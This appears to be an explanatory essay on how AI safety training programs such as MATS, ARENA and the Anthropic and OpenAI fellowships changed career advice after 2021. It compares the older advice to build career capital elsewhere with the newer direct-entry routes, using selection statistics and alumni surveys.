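# How the growth of AI safety fellowships after 2021 changed advice on entering the field directly

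## The choice newcomers faced, and the advice before 2021

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, through technical research and policy. The field is young, and for years newcomers had no standard degree to take and few junior posts to apply for. Since 2021, courses, mentored research fellowships and training posts at AI companies have grown to fill that gap, and advisers have increasingly pointed newcomers to them. This section describes the advice newcomers got before these programs existed, as a baseline for judging how far the programs changed it.

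Take someone facing the choice. Ruth is 23, has just finished a computer science degree, programs well, has never trained a neural network, and wants to work on AI safety. She can try now: apply to a safety team, apply for a fellowship, or start a project of her own and show it to people. That is direct entry, and it still counts as direct entry if she first spends a couple of months studying for the interview. Or she can spend years in a doctorate, a software company or a government department and move across later, which is preparing elsewhere. (A doctorate blurs the line if its topic is itself a safety problem, though what Ruth mostly gets for those years is still training.)

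The case for preparing elsewhere rests on career capital. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* defines career capital as anything that puts a person in a better position to make a difference later: skills, connections, credentials, character, and enough savings to get by on.

Most of the advice Ruth would have found before 2021 came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and argument. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit in that movement, published career guides, ran a podcast and advised people one to one. Researchers and engineers already in the field wrote about how they had entered it. Anyone could post on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, and people there regularly argued that the professionals were wrong.

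### A doctorate, or six weeks

The established route into technical safety research was a doctorate in machine learning, which took four to seven years. It was less clear how strong a student had to be for this to make sense. In early 2018, some leading safety researchers told 80,000 Hours that candidates should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programs. 80,000 Hours settled on the top ten in its published review, but admitted in *Our mistakes*, a public list of its errors, that it did not know which bar was right. Some people it had advised in 2017 were already following the older recommendation, and it was not sure enough of the new one to tell them to switch. It noted in mitigation that a machine-learning doctorate is also decent preparation for AI policy or engineering.

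In November of that year, Wiblin and Harris (2018) published *PhD or programming?*, a podcast interview with two people who had left doctorates. Daniel Ziegler had entered Stanford's machine-learning program with almost no background in the subject. The doctorate might have taken six years, but he went on leave after two weeks and then decided to try for the safety team at OpenAI. He and a housemate worked from a list of about fifty papers on deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial, error and reward). He read twenty or thirty of them and rebuilt a handful of the algorithms in code, spending two to ten days on each. After six weeks, he interviewed and got the job. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that also works on AI safety, made him an offer too.

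The other guest, Catherine Olsson, had left a doctorate in computational neuroscience after three years and was now an engineer at Google Brain. She turned the method into a written guide, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). She wrote that readers might need no further preparation for some safety-team jobs if they had a technical degree, could pass a Google software-engineering interview, and would move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. For jobs that involved building and debugging machine-learning models, she estimated that they would need 200 hours or more of extra practice, about five weeks full time. She advised them to reimplement well-known algorithms rather than attempt original research or master a long reading list, and to email their preferred team early on so that its manager could tell them what to leave out.

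Direct entry was already respectable advice in 2018, but for rather few people. The guide's sample of openings came from six employers: OpenAI, MIRI, DeepMind, Google, the research group Ought, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. OpenAI's safety team had about six members, and Ziegler had been its first research engineer. He also had an MIT degree, solid undergraduate research and a place at Stanford before the six weeks began, and an interview with two people who succeeded cannot show how many others tried the same thing and failed. Olsson told Wiblin that the path might be shorter than people think, but "at least right now, in 2018", and only in areas where the questions were settled enough to hand to an engineer. Other areas still needed people who could make initial progress on unexplored problems.

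Many people wanted the shortcut anyway. Bye (2019), in *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*, reported that software engineers often asked Carey, a safety researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, how they could quit their jobs and apply for safety jobs. Ziegler reviewed Carey's answer and, in the forum copy of the piece, suggested rough reimplementations of several papers in addition to one full replication.

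If no safety team hired Ruth, her fallback under Olsson's guide was to take a job that taught relevant skills and move into safety later, or to do a one-year residency at Google, OpenAI, Facebook, Uber or Microsoft. Dedicated safety fellowships such as MATS had not yet started.

### The consulting detour

A reader who came to 80,000 Hours through its main career guide got nearly the opposite impression. 80,000 Hours' *In which career can you make the most difference?* (2014) had already put career capital first among the factors for ranking careers. The career guide, which 80,000 Hours (2023) describes as its core content from 2016 to 2019, went further. Its book version (80,000 Hours, 2017) named failing to build *flexible* career capital, the kind that is useful in many lines of work, as one of two common early-career mistakes. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Career capital* lists the options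 80,000 Hours recommended at the time, including high-performing organizations, quantitative graduate degrees and highly transferable skills. Management consulting was a favored example, so the advice for Ruth was roughly to get an offer from McKinsey and decide about AI later.

80,000 Hours thought by December 2017 that this had gone wrong. Its annual review that month, which it later reproduced in its list of mistakes, noted that engaged readers were going into consulting, software engineering and tech start-ups. It now thought these were rarely the best early options for people focused on its top problem areas. It advised most of them to enter one of its recommended paths directly, or perhaps go to graduate school.

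One reason was that someone who already knows she wants to work on AI safety gains more from contacts and knowledge in that field than from a credential that helps a little in every field, and she can often gain them in a job that does some good at once. The other was that 80,000 Hours believed the discount rate on talent was high in some of its career paths and had risen, meaning that a capable worker this year was worth much more than the same worker next year. If the rate were 20 percent a year (an invented figure), five years of preparation would have to make a newcomer about two and a half times as useful, for the rest of a long career, to break even with starting now. She would have to improve even more if she would otherwise have spent those years learning on the job.

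The second argument was weaker than it looked, because 80,000 Hours had made two errors that favored direct entry. In its 2018 review, it backed away from its own survey figures on discount rates and the value of recent hires because it had given too little thought to how much senior staff time goes into hiring and managing newcomers. In 2019 it found a related error in its impact evaluation. When it took credit for getting someone into a job sooner, it had not properly counted the career capital the person would have built up in the meantime.

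80,000 Hours was slow to publish the correction. It had planned a clarifying article for January 2018, but at the end of that year two major drafts were still unpublished for lack of writing time. The old page still misrepresented its views, and it had only recently added a warning at the top, after criticism on the EA Forum that it accepted as fair. Around 2019 it published an article on consulting. It called the enthusiasm for consulting a mistaken impression, and partly blamed its old guide for featuring consulting and other prestigious corporate jobs so prominently. It now argued that anyone with an offer from a top firm could probably find something better by searching more widely. The people it had seen go into corporate jobs and come back did not seem clearly ahead of those who had never left.

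The February 2023 edition of the book (80,000 Hours, 2023) still had the chapter heading that called a lack of flexible career capital a mistake. 80,000 Hours replaced this advice that September. *What you should know about our updated career guide* (2023) gives the new rule as "get good at something useful" and recommends concrete back-up plans instead of general transferability. A footnote to *Announcing the new 80,000 Hours career guide* formally drops the claim that lacking flexible career capital is a mistake. Readers could therefore still find the 2016 advice more than five years after 80,000 Hours had concluded that most people focused on its top problems should do something else.

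### "Talent-constrained"

Newcomers can enter the field directly only if someone hires them. Around 2015, people in effective altruism began to say that the movement was "talent-constrained", meaning shorter of people than of money, and many graduates took this as an invitation to apply. By early 2019, enough of them had failed to find work at the movement's organizations that a post about it set off a long argument on the EA Forum. Koehler (2019) tried to clear up the misunderstanding in *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job-search frustrations*, written shortly before Koehler joined the staff of 80,000 Hours. Koehler explained that a "talent gap" meant a shortage of particular skills, and that a bright, committed graduate could easily lack all of them. The post added that most people's best options lay outside the movement's own organizations, and that taking substantial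 time to develop a missing skill could be worth it.

80,000 Hours conceded in its 2018 review that its talk of talent gaps had added to the confusion. A year later, it also conceded that people were focusing too much on jobs at effective altruist organizations "given the number of positions". It expanded its job board, almost entirely with jobs outside those organizations. Readers also overestimated its focus on AI. In an informal poll in early 2020, highly engaged members of the movement guessed that it valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-run future, two to five times as highly as its staff actually did.

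These jobs were at grantmakers, charities and research institutes as well as safety teams, so the shortage is only indirect evidence about AI safety hiring. But people looking for AI safety jobs seem to have had similar expectations. Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, recalled being pretty sure during his own job search that getting into the field would be easy, an impression he got mostly from other students.

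Ngo's *The career and the community* (March 2019) makes the fullest case from the period for preparing elsewhere. He argued that the work people do in their first few years is worth much less than what they can do later, so doing good immediately should not weigh heavily in choosing a first job. Employers have to pay and supervise new graduates, and Ngo guessed (a "very uninformed" guess, he said) that new graduates take between six months and two years to become a net benefit. He also argued that the important skills transfer fairly well between jobs and that most of the best mentors work outside the movement. He thought someone who came back after building a career elsewhere might be worth more than ten times as much as the same person straight out of university, though he was very unsure of that too.

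He also had an explanation for why the advice leaned the other way. Most of the people giving out money and career advice worked at effective altruist organizations, and young people admired them. Each organization wanted as many applicants as it could get. Students could conclude that a job at one of these organizations was the only success that counted, even if nobody told them anything false.

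One worry about Ngo's plan is that the jobs will be gone by the time people return with experience. He predicted that the number of jobs would keep growing, and would grow faster if applicants needed no supervision. An 80,000 Hours adviser, replying on the forum, thought he overvalued broad career capital. In the organization's experience, people were more often further along a particular path after five or ten years if they had built experience aimed at it. Neither side had much data. Ngo labeled his main assumptions as assumptions, and the adviser was generalizing from people she had seen. Both liked the idea of starting at a top think tank, and Ngo agreed that people who were an excellent fit and learned fast should probably go straight in. They disagreed mostly about how well skills carry over from one field to another.

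*My mistakes on the path to impact*, posted on the forum in late 2020, is a first-person account of failing to find a job in effective altruism. The writer had studied mathematics in Germany and, once talk of talent constraints began, assumed that a job in the movement would follow. Good grades seemed unnecessary, so the writer stopped working for them, and did little to learn programming or research skills. In 2018 the writer sent about seven applications, all to effective altruist organizations. Four reached the last stage, but none led to a job. The closest was a three-month trial at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which fell through over a visa. After more than two years of unemployment or underemployment, the writer joined the British civil service as an entry-level data analyst in January 2020, was much happier, and had been promoted by November.

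The writer applied for seven jobs and acknowledges that this is too few for anyone who wants a job. But there were not many more jobs of this kind to apply for, and reaching the final round for four of the seven suggests that the writer had a realistic chance of being hired. 80,000 Hours' written guidance at the time told readers to keep their options open and have a back-up plan, but the writer had listened to the community's version of the advice instead. The writer would have done better with flexible career capital, which 80,000 Hours was then discouraging people from building.

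Before the fellowships grew, advisers had therefore already shifted from recommending preparation elsewhere toward recommending direct entry, and some had shifted partway back. Timing alone is not enough to attribute a further shift toward direct entry after 2021 to the programs.

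## The programs and how they grew after 2021

In her 2018 guide, Catherine Olsson told readers to practice on their own for about five weeks and then apply for a job. By 2026, Ruth could spend those weeks in a London classroom with free accommodation, then apply for a paid research post under an experienced mentor. She could also join a part-time project team or apply for a lab residency, which is a fellowship run by an AI company. Some of these programs began before 2021. The best known of them accepts about one applicant in twenty.

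### Project teams and engineering courses

AI Safety Camp first ran in 2018. Someone proposes a research project, and applicants join a team that works on it part time for a few months, mostly online. The camp generally pays participants nothing, so they tend to keep their jobs or degrees during it. A participant would finish with a piece of joint work to show and a fair idea of whether they like research. The commitment is small enough that they could still start a doctorate in the autumn.

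Engineering courses teach practical machine learning to people who can already program. Redwood Research, a safety research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran an early three-week bootcamp in January 2022. The best-known current course is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, an in-person bootcamp in London that lasts four to five weeks. The optional first week covers the basics of neural networks and would suit someone who has never trained one. The rest is full-time, hands-on work, much of it on large language models. ARENA pays for food, housing and travel.

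The ARENA course lasts about as long as the solo practice that Olsson recommended, but adds a set curriculum and classmates doing the same exercises in the same room. It turns advice that already existed in 2018 into an organized program. ARENA runs the course often, with the seventh held in January 2026, the eighth in May and the ninth in October.

Some students go from ARENA into jobs. In its call for the May course, ARENA mentioned alumni who had become safety engineers at Apollo Research and METR, two nonprofits that test AI systems for dangerous behavior, and at the British government's AI Security Institute. But it first listed other programs that alumni had gone on to, MATS and the LASR and Pivotal fellowships, so for many students the course is preparation for applying to another program.

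### MATS, from one mentor to a hundred

In the autumn of 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran a six-week trial of a program called ML Alignment Theory Scholars, or MATS. (Alignment is the part of AI safety that aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.) Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was the only mentor. The trial ended with a writing task, which SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* describes. Hubinger selected existing research, mostly forum posts, and each participant chose one piece to explain and extend. He then judged the results and decided who would go on to do new research with a mentor. SERI expected to publish ten to fifteen of the participants' posts, so there were probably about that many participants. Open Philanthropy supported this first program with three grants totaling $195,000.

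For the summer of 2022, SERI had six mentors, including Hubinger. Each wrote questions to pick out people they would be happy to supervise, and applicants answered the questions of every mentor they wanted to work with. Those who got in read and discussed one research agenda for four weeks, at about ten hours a week. They then spent two weeks on a trial project with their mentor. If that went well, they moved to Berkeley for eight weeks of full-time research. They received $6,000 for the training and the trial and $16,000 at the end, and SERI covered their housing and other expenses.

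SERI thought a program like this would work because it believed that many people could do alignment research but were stopped by mundane obstacles: they knew no mentors, had no peers to talk to, lacked savings or could not tolerate the risk. SERI proposed to supply contacts and savings, both forms of career capital, in a summer, whereas the older advice was to spend years acquiring them.

It could do this for only a few people. SERI said mentor time was its limiting constraint and that it would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. At least on paper, the early fellowship suited people who had already done part of their preparation elsewhere. Its ideal applicant had done technical research and knew the field as well as someone who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory reading course. For the following winter cohort, SERI added that the research experience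 should ideally be at postgraduate level.

That winter cohort had seventeen mentors, including Richard Ngo, who had argued in 2019 that most people should build skills elsewhere first. Participants trained online for six weeks and did research in Berkeley for about two months, with one or two hours of a mentor's time a week. The pay was the same but this time came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker. SERI told applicants that they might afterwards find a job at an alignment organization, continue in academia, or live on grants as independent researchers. It suggested two funders for independent research, including the FTX Future Fund, whose backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt in the week the training began.

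Open Philanthropy's support grew about as fast as the list of mentors. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,008,127 for the second cohort. For the third, it recommended $2,047,268 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps university groups, and $1,538,000 through a charity called AI Safety Support. The third cohort's total of about $3.6 million was more than eighteen times what the first cohort received.

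As MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) grew, it moved away from theory. After the winter of 2023–24, it planned to add governance mentors, check more applicants for software engineering ability, and reduce the share of interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a neural network. It also planned an advisory board to help choose mentors, since its staff could not judge every research area. A year later, MATS described the result as a "chain of trust", in which advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects.

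According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the summer 2026 cohort was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS then moved to three cohorts a year and started its first autumn cohort on September 28, with new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organizations. By the time it advertised the winter 2027 cohort, MATS counted 631 alumni.

### What a MATS fellow does

The main program lasts ten to twelve weeks, and fellows normally work 40 hours a week on one research project. Most work in Berkeley, and the rest work in London or, occasionally, from home. MATS's *Autumn 2026* promises at least an hour a week with a mentor and more frequent contact by chat. A MATS research manager also meets most fellows weekly to help with planning and stalled projects. Fellows submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

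How a fellow spends each week depends heavily on the mentor. In the stream that Anthropic's researchers run, mentors pitch projects in the first week, fellows try some for a few days and say which they prefer, and everyone has a project from the second week. The Alignment Research Center, a small theory group, gives each fellow one to three hours with a mentor every week and expects fellows to spend about a quarter of their time working with others or learning about others' research. One biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week about strategy but no help debugging code. Ruth, who programs well but has never done research, might do far better with some of these mentors than with others.

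After the first twelve weeks, MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and MATS reports that about 75 percent continue into it. Selection is based on a mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's written plan and poster. MATS estimates that about 60 percent of the time fellows spend with it falls in the extension. A typical fellow therefore stays for nine months or more, and fellows' outcomes often reflect most of a year of paid research rather than a summer course.

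### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

Until recently, each MATS mentor's stream reviewed its own applicants. In 2026 MATS centralized the process and published an unsigned analysis of how it went, based on five cohorts of applications (MATS, 2026). MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the exact counts at each step.

In the first stage, 2,203 people filled in a general form about their background, experience and motivation and chose the research tracks that interested them. MATS expected this to take an hour or two. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* puts it at one to three hours for the following cohort. A large language model screened the forms and removed only 212 applicants, who clearly fell below a minimum standard. The model also suggested mentors who might suit each applicant.

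In the second stage, a language model graded the remaining 1,991 applications against scoring guides. For the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems and drew by far the most applicants, the formula was:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS based 50 percent of the technical execution grade on machine-learning engineering, 30 percent on software engineering and 20 percent on mathematics. It also multiplied the research grade by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen streams, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant.

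This multiplier matters a good deal. Suppose Ruth and another applicant both get 8 out of 10 for research (the scale and the grades are invented), but Ruth's project was about databases and the other applicant's was about the problem the mentor studies. The other applicant gets 4 points toward the total and Ruth gets 2.4. To make up the difference, Ruth would need a technical execution score more than four and a half points higher, also out of ten. As MATS says, it requires no prior experience in AI safety, but relevant experience helps a lot. The formula penalizes preparation that is far from the mentor's subject, but it does not favor direct entry as such, because a doctorate on a closely related topic would help just as much.

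MATS describes this stage as sending on about the top 600 people by score, but according to the records, 804 reached the mentors. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* attributes part of the difference to exceptions to the cut-off. MATS let 14 people through because they scored in the top tenth on a coding test, and another 133 because the language model had matched them to particular streams.

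In the last stage, applicants chose the streams they wanted. Mentors then invited 519 people to a work test, interview or similar check, and put 189 on their ranked lists. MATS made offers to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list. The offer rate was 5.7 percent, or 5.5 percent using the round numbers MATS usually gives, about 120 offers to 2,200 applicants. Offers went to 6.4 percent of applicants who chose the empirical track and 3.8 percent of those who chose policy and strategy, though many people chose more than one track.

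This selection process does not pick out good researchers very well, according to MATS's own evidence. In three cohorts, the coding test predicted who got in. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70 to 78 percent of the time. But among those admitted, the score had almost no relation to how highly mentors later rated their work. Everything in the application together explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in those ratings in three successive cohorts, which MATS summarizes, a little loosely, as at most about a quarter.

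Some of this weakness comes from how fellows are selected and rated. Mentors rate only the people they admitted, most of whom already had good scores, so even a useful test could look useless among them. The ratings are also rough, because mentors tend to give fellows they like high marks for everything. Still, a rejection from MATS is fairly weak evidence that Ruth could not do the work, and she would be sensible to apply again. In 2026, people who reapplied did better than first-time applicants, though nobody knows whether they had improved or whether stronger candidates are more likely to apply again.

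There is no clear sign that growth lowered the standard of fellows before the summer 2026 cohort. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* compares four successive cohorts and finds average mentor ratings between about 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all of them. However, mentors may grade each cohort against what they have come to expect, in which case the average would stay flat even if the fellows changed. The summer 2026 fellows had no ratings yet when MATS did the analysis.

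MATS graded applications with its own language model. It forbids applicants to use language models to write any part of the application, except where a test explicitly allows it, and monitors for violations.

Other mentored fellowships work similarly. The best known is Astra, which Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, started in 2024. It also pairs newcomers with established researchers for a fixed period of full-time work.

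### Fellowships at the AI companies

Olsson had already suggested a company residency as one fallback in 2018, when OpenAI had a residency that taught machine learning in general. The newer company programs are closer to MATS, in that the fellow does a research project under a mentor and is expected to publish it.

Anthropic announced its Fellows Program in December 2024, with the first cohort due to begin in March 2025. It planned for 10 to 15 fellows, who would work full time for six months without becoming employees. Anthropic aimed the program mainly at mid-career technical professionals who had prepared elsewhere and wanted to move into safety. Ruth was not in that group, but she could apply because the program was open to people at any career stage.

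The program has since grown quickly. Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. It has shortened the program to four months and now says that applicants need no doctorate, publications or earlier machine-learning experience. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor's help. Fellows aim to produce a public result, usually a paper, and more than 65 percent have published work from their time there.

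Some of this growth may not be in safety research. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, lists five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. At least two of these could exist at any AI company. If the total of 200 covers all five, the number who did safety research is smaller.

For its May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic offered fellows $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Applicants went through reference checks, technical assessments and interviews, and then a research discussion. Anthropic did not guarantee jobs, though it has hired many fellows. It also did not sponsor visas, so fellows already needed the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. MATS does arrange American visas, and about half its fellows come from abroad.

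OpenAI followed with a pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. OpenAI (2026) invited applications from outside researchers, engineers and practitioners, including social scientists and people who study how humans use computers. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors and must produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper or a dataset. They get a monthly stipend and computing support, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. (Anthropic's fellows also work mainly with openly available models and public tools.) OpenAI's announcement did not give the stipend amount. The news aggregator Particle's *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* gives $3,850 a week, which would match Anthropic's rate.

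Constellation runs Astra. It also manages recruitment and the Berkeley workspace for Anthropic's program and lets OpenAI's fellows work in its offices.

### Size, pay and time compared

| Program | First run | Length | Pay | Size at the start | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 2018 | A few months, part time | Generally none | Unknown | Unknown |
| Redwood Research bootcamp | January 2022 | Three weeks | Unknown | Unknown | No longer runs |
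| ARENA | By 2023 | 4–5 weeks | Food, housing and travel; stipend unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| MATS | Late 2021 | Six-week trial; now 10–12 weeks, plus an optional 6–12 months | $22,000 in summer 2022; $15,000 in summer 2026; $5,000 a month in autumn 2026; housing on top | Probably 10–15 | 120 in summer 2026; autumn 2026 unknown |
| Astra | 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI residency | By 2018 | One year in 2018 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
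| Anthropic Fellows Program | March 2025 | Six months; now four | $3,850 a week | 10–15 planned | Over 200 in all since early 2025; autumn 2026 cohort unknown |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | September 2026 | Just under five months | Reportedly $3,850 a week | Unknown | First cohort still under way |

The unknown cells make it hard to calculate the total number of places. They also make it hard to say whether MATS is unusually selective, since comparable admissions counts for the other programs are missing here.

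The weekly stipend at MATS fell from $2,000 in the summer of 2022 ($16,000 for eight weeks in Berkeley) to $1,250 in the summer of 2026 ($15,000 for twelve weeks), and the autumn rate was slightly lower. Fellows in the summer of 2026 also got free housing, free meals and $12,000 for computing, but Anthropic was paying about three times as much a week in cash. MATS will raise its stipend to $6,400 a month for the winter 2027 cohort, and to $7,680 a month for fellows who stay on for an extension.

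All of these programs take months, while a doctorate takes years, but a newcomer may need several of them in a row. Suppose Ruth had started at ARENA on January 5, 2026. Applications for the summer MATS cohort closed on January 18, in the second week of her course, so she would probably have aimed for the autumn cohort. If she got in on her first attempt, she would finish the main program on December 4, and an extension would keep her at MATS until some time between June and December 2027. The whole route would take seventeen to twenty-three months. She would spend nine to fifteen of those months in programs, mostly doing paid research, and would have to support herself for the nearly eight months between ARENA and MATS.

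## What a program gives a newcomer, and where alumni go

After seventeen to twenty-three months on that route, Ruth would still have no higher degree and might have no job. She would have some machine-learning skills, probably a piece of public research, and a mentor and colleagues who know her work. As evidence that this is enough for a career in the field, the programs mainly cite how many of their alumni now work in AI safety. Most of these figures are high, but it is much harder to tell whether the alumni would have got there without a program.

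### What fellows get in a few months

The most obvious benefit is paid time. Someone with a full-time job can rarely put forty hours a week into research, and someone without one can rarely afford to. One MATS alumnus praised two months of working without having to think about food or logistics. Money mattered less than one might expect, though. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 30 percent said they would have taken part for no stipend at all. (The stipend in the summer of 2023 was $4,800 a month.)

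A mentor saves time by supplying the research question. Ruth can write code, but on her own she would have little idea which experiments were worth running or had already been tried. Olsson's short route needed questions that somebody had already settled. A mentor settles the question for each fellow individually, so a newcomer can start in an area she does not yet know well. In the 2024 survey, 72 percent of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value. The mentors who helped least generally had very little time for their fellows or little mentoring experience.

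Alumni rated their peers even more highly, with 82 percent giving them one of those two top ratings. Almost two-thirds had met a research collaborator through MATS, and just over half had met a mentor or adviser. Fifteen percent had made none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about.

Fellows who stay long enough also finish with work they can show. Of the alumni surveyed, 68 percent had published alignment research during or since the program, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where a lot of alignment research appears without peer review. The ten-week main program is often too short for more than that. Fellows who stayed for a four-month extension in 2024 told MATS that they had only just built up momentum in the main program, and many did not produce work that outsiders could judge until the extension. About three-quarters of the extension fellows published a paper,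 a post or code.

Finally, a fellow gets a reference from someone employers know. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS recommended that programs standardize their mentors' evaluations of fellows. MATS also relies on such references. When it chose its summer 2026 fellows, it found that references from people at AI safety organizations predicted selection better than any other kind. Daniel Ziegler, by contrast, learned what he needed for OpenAI by studying a reading list alone for six weeks, with no mentor to evaluate his work.

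A course such as ARENA offers less of this and more teaching. The 26 people who finished its May–June 2026 course told ARENA that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average, compared with five in London. Saving about a month is useful but unlikely to change anyone's career. One participant thought the main benefit was that the course "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". When ARENA asked the 29 members of its January 2026 course to name the most valuable thing they had gained, 14 mentioned machine-learning skills, 12 connections in the field, 12 confidence and only six better career prospects.

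Ruth wants to know whether the skills or the contacts matter more. She could learn many of the same skills in an ordinary engineering job, but she could not get to know AI safety researchers there. The evidence is mixed. In the 2024 survey, 49 percent said that MATS had helped them in hiring rounds by improving their research or technical skills, and 38 percent said it had helped by giving them legible career capital, meaning things an employer can see at a glance, such as a paper or the name of a selective program.

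In the results table of a later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, skills come first, with 32 respondents, followed by a stronger resume (30), connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The write-up by MATS on the same page instead describes connections and a stronger resume as the dominant answers and skills as named less often. The two can be reconciled by adding the resume, connections and reference answers together, which gives 75 mentions against 32 for skills, but the write-up does not include that total. It is part of the same unsigned analysis as the 2026 selection figures and is on a separate website from MATS's own, so the safest conclusion is that alumni value both skills and connections.

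### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

MATS has published the most detailed account of where its alumni went. In early to mid 2024 it surveyed everyone from its first four cohorts, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 people (46 percent) replied. Of these, 49 percent were working or interning on AI alignment or control (control means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if its goals are bad), and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. MATS's headline figure of 78 percent combines the two groups.

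Only one respondent, or 1.4 percent, was working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. MATS first published this figure as 7 percent, then corrected it. Two more alumni working on capabilities replied too late to be counted, and including them would have raised the figure to 4.1 percent. The line between capabilities and safety work is also unclear, since the fuller list MATS posted on the EA Forum describes one of these jobs as alignment and pretraining (the first stage of building a language model).

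The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40 percent of respondents, a master's for another 40 percent, and a PhD for 20 percent. Respondents do not divide neatly into people who entered the field directly and people who prepared elsewhere, because many used the fellowship to find out what to prepare for. One was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, continuing research begun at MATS. Another had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College with an idea from the program. Many were pursuing academic careers or considering government work, and one wanted to work on AI policy in the US government mainly to build experience.

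The hiring results are more modest than the headline suggests. Of the 72 respondents, 54 percent had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64 percent accepted an offer. Even if everyone who reached that stage gave details, at most about 25 people reported taking a job this way. Others may have found work without a formal process or returned to posts they already had. At least several months after finishing the main program, 39 percent of respondents said job recommendations would help them, and 46 percent wanted more research collaborators.

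MATS also asked whether the program had made anything worse, and many alumni said no. The rest gave some specific costs:

- One would probably have spent more time practicing coding, though perhaps not much more overall, because research on the theory of AI agents would have taken some of the time anyway.
- A former machine-learning engineer thought that staying in the old job would have brought more improvement as an engineer, because the technical problems there were harder.
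- A doctoral student's relationship with a supervisor suffered slightly, since the work at MATS had nothing to do with the thesis.
- One alumnus wished to have come a year later, after learning more machine learning at ARENA, and worried that having attended once would count against a second application.
- Another left feeling out of place in the AI safety community and became less involved.

The first two complaints are what we would expect from Ngo's 2019 argument for preparing elsewhere. Fellows learn to run quick experiments on a mentor's question, while engineers who stay at a company learn to build things that have to keep working. The complaints come from open-ended answers, so nobody counted how common they were. The respondents also still cared enough about MATS to fill in its survey.

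### Five months after the 2024 extension

The results of a smaller follow-up were less encouraging. MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants to the extension that ended in July 2024. About five months after it ended, 18 of those fellows answered questions about what they were doing. MATS reports that 61 percent were working full time on AI safety, 22 percent were doing some safety-related work, and 17 percent had no job. By employment, 33 percent were independent researchers, 22 percent were studying for a doctorate, and 6 percent worked at technical safety organizations.

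Eighteen people replied, so each accounts for almost six percentage points. Eleven were working on safety full time, three had no job, and one was at a technical safety organization. Elsewhere in the retrospective, MATS says about 17 percent, or three people, joined established organizations, but it doesn't explain the difference. One fellow had also co-founded a safety organization, Decode Research.

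This is not what the fellows had wanted. Of the 16 who answered a survey near the end of the extension, almost all hoped to join an existing safety organization. Many wanted to work at a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced AI systems. MATS could not identify anyone who had planned to join a frontier lab and clearly did so, although one fellow took a technical job outside safety at one of these labs. Doctoral places seem to have been easier to get, and two people whose first choice was academia were in doctoral programs.

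At least 60 percent of the fellows in that earlier survey worried about their technical readiness, citing job advertisements that asked for three to five years of software or machine-learning engineering. MATS acknowledges that the program does not seem to fully address this. A fellowship can give Ruth a research result and a reference, but not the years of engineering experience that some employers want. MATS also blamed inadequate back-up plans, the difficulty of moving from a supervised program into industry, and the shortage of safety jobs.

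Five months is a short time to look for a research job, and some of the three may have found one soon afterwards. Still, mentors had endorsed these fellows and reviewers had approved them for extra time, yet one in six of those who replied had no income after the program.

### Public profiles and other programs' figures

Because surveys miss people who do not answer, some researchers look alumni up instead. Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, a research center for AI governance. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) describes this as the largest alumni dataset in the field. About 80 percent of the alumni seemed to be working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgment to decide who counted, and he calls the result directional.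 He also estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5 percent, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. Someone who did a fellowship and then went back to banking has less reason to list it, so people who left the field are probably underrepresented. The dataset also includes current fellows, who are by definition doing AI safety work. Clay did not check alumni at a set time after the fellowship, so the 80 percent mixes people who have stayed in the field for years with people who have only just finished their fellowship.

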